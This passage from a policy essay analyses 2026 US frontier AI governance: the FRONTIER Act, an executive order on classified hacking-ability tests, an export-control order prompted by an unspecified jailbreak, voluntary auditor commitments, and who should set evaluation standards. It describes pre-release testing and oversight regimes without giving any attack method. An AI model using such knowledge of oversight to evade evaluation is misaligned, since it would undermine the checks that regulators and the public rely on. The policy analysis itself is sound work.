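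If the bill did pass, it would stop states from imposing new auditing duties on frontier developers, and Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. The Illinois audits might then never begin. The loss might be small, because the bill has its own yearly compliance audit, due within a year of enactment. But developers can't be sure in December 2026 which audit to prepare for.

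### The June executive order

A president can act much faster than a legislature. President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier AI on 21 May 2026, but he rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version on 2 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

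According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the order gave three agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers share covered models with the government up to 30 days before release. The government finished the framework in August, so it set up pre-release access in about two months, while Illinois will take 19 months to begin yearly audits.

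The order gained this speed partly through secrecy. Developers can't look up the threshold in advance. The Federation of American Scientists adds that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so a hospital or power company that wants early access can't tell whether it qualifies. The tests also cover only hacking, so they would miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless it was also good at breaking into computers.

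The order has little formal force. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that it expressly disclaims any authority to create a licensing requirement. A future president could quickly revoke it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form", though it has proved less voluntary in practice.

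### The export-control order

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

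The order was the fastest and most forceful measure of 2026, but it was also very hard to predict. The classified threshold was not due for another seven weeks, so Anthropic had no agreed standard to meet before or after the launch. Few people had seen the evidence, so the public could not judge whether the jailbreak behind the order justified it. The next developer to launch a strong model had to guess what might bring a similar order.

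The FRONTIER Act would create a more regular procedure for such orders. The Secretary of Commerce would have to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, so a provisional order would have been long enough to cover that period.

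The bill would make this the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, and a court would have to decide whether that reason was a pretext.

### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September took a friendlier approach. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

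The companies should therefore have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, without waiting for a legislature to vote or an agency to write rules. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company that missed the deadline would mainly risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure, though after June that displeasure may be a stronger incentive than it sounds.

The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so they will have to agree on the scope of the work without knowing what it has to include. A company could choose a firm that is good at checking security procedures and then learn that the standards require experts on model behaviour, so the contracts should allow for changes in February. The standards should also copy the Illinois rules on fees and financial interests, since nothing else would stop a company from hiring an auditor that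 depends on it for other business.

Like the Illinois law, the two deadlines concern a company's internal controls. They could make the company's own tests more trustworthy, but they don't give anyone the right to test the next model before it ships.

### What belongs in the statute

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for legislators. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious risks. The report defends California's earlier transparency law, SB 53, as a way out. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims.

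A law for a testing body could divide the work in a similar way. The statute would fix the duties, powers and independence rules, which change slowly, and the testing body would keep the tests up to date. The entries in the last column are only illustrations.

| Decision | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Legislature | The developer provides the model 20 business days before release |
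| Powers | Legislature | The evaluator can use a helpful-only version and interview staff |
| Independence | Legislature | The developer can't choose the evaluator or set its fee |
| Acceptable risk | A public official, in a published rule | Jailbreaks for help with a virus must work less than 1 per cent of the time |
| Test | Testing body | 300 attempts with new prompts, all of which must fail |

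The last row is better left out of the statute. If Illinois had written METR's tasks into its law in May 2026, they would have been too easy by June, when METR could not find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. A legislature that chose an evaluation would probably choose badly and then need another vote to replace it.

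A computing threshold written into a statute can become outdated. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with fewer operations. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it, so a small, efficient and dangerous model would fall outside the law until Congress acted again.

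The same bill handles testing methods much better. An IVO would have to explain in its licence application how it planned to keep its methods current, and it would lose its licence if they became obsolete. Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, praises the bill for setting a goal without fixing any one testing method in law. Fathom has a stake in the idea, but the pace of change over the past year supports its point.

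Flexible tests are useful only if testers have time to run them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI, the American government's testing centre, would have to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could launch anyway. The rule would therefore work only if CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. If four developers each released five major models a year and CAISI could complete only 12 evaluations, eight of the 20 models would be released without a completed evaluation.

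Removing the deadline would let a slow agency hold up a launch indefinitely. A better rule would pause the deadline whenever the developer is late in providing access, and let CAISI hand overflow work to evaluators it has already approved. The institute also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier companies, a government-run test might be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. This is a serious argument against building a large IVO industry, at least for pre-release tests.

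### When access depends on goodwill

Until a law like this exists, a testing body can work only with developers that give it access. A developer could end the arrangement just when a finding mattered most, so critics can fairly question the value of such a body. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies. It can also depend on governments, as AISI found when the White House asked American developers to hold back their new models.

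Nearly everything the public has learned from outside tests before release came from access that developers gave voluntarily. If METR and AISI had waited for a legal right to access, they would have no record of earlier models to compare new ones with, and far fewer people would know how to run the tests. A law passed in 2028 would then give evaluators access they were not ready to use.

Contracts can make sudden withdrawal harder. A developer could agree to give six months' notice before ending access, which at Anthropic's recent pace would cover the next four or five launches. It could also agree to let the evaluator announce the notice publicly, so that customers would know before access ended. A developer could still break the contract or refuse to sign another, but it could no longer leave quietly.

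A statute can also be undone. Congress may override the Illinois audit requirement before the audits begin, and a later legislature could repeal it. For the next few years, the safest arrangement is probably a combination of contracts, which provide access now, and a statute, which covers developers that refuse to sign or decide to leave.

### Who controls the standards

If the testing body writes the tests, unelected specialists will have a large say in which models count as safe, and most legislators won't be able to follow their methods. Industry may have more influence over the standards than the public does. California's law, for instance, requires the working groups that advise on its IVO scheme to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

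Developers already make these decisions with even less public control, because they write their own safety frameworks and can change them. That only partly answers the objection, because people are more likely to trust a result backed by a government's authority, and courts may give it weight. Under California's original draft, a private body's certificate would have shifted the burden of proof onto an injured person. A legislature that wants to give a test result that much legal effect should approve the standard behind it.

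Specialists can measure a risk, but a public authority should decide whether to accept it, just as it should decide whether to delay a release. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue that IVOs should not determine which risks call for government intervention.

The FRONTIER Act blurs this line because it would have a private IVO judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would have to weigh, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of a deadly epidemic. Two honest evaluators with the same test results could easily disagree, and neither would be accountable to the people whose lives were at risk.

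The bill could fix this by requiring the Under Secretary to publish specific limits for each kind of risk, after public consultation, and having IVOs judge only whether a developer meets them. Requiring the Senate to confirm that official would also help. As written, the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce make the appointment alone, and the department's change of mind over CAISI's director in April showed how quickly such a job can change hands.

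Legislators can also oversee testing without choosing the tests. In California, every IVO will have to send the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether IVOs were still independent of the AI industry. The testing body would need to keep its current questions secret, but it could publish its methods and retired tasks and let a few cleared legislative staff inspect the rest. A legislature could make the body's powers expire after five years unless it voted to renew them, so members would have to review the results at least that often.
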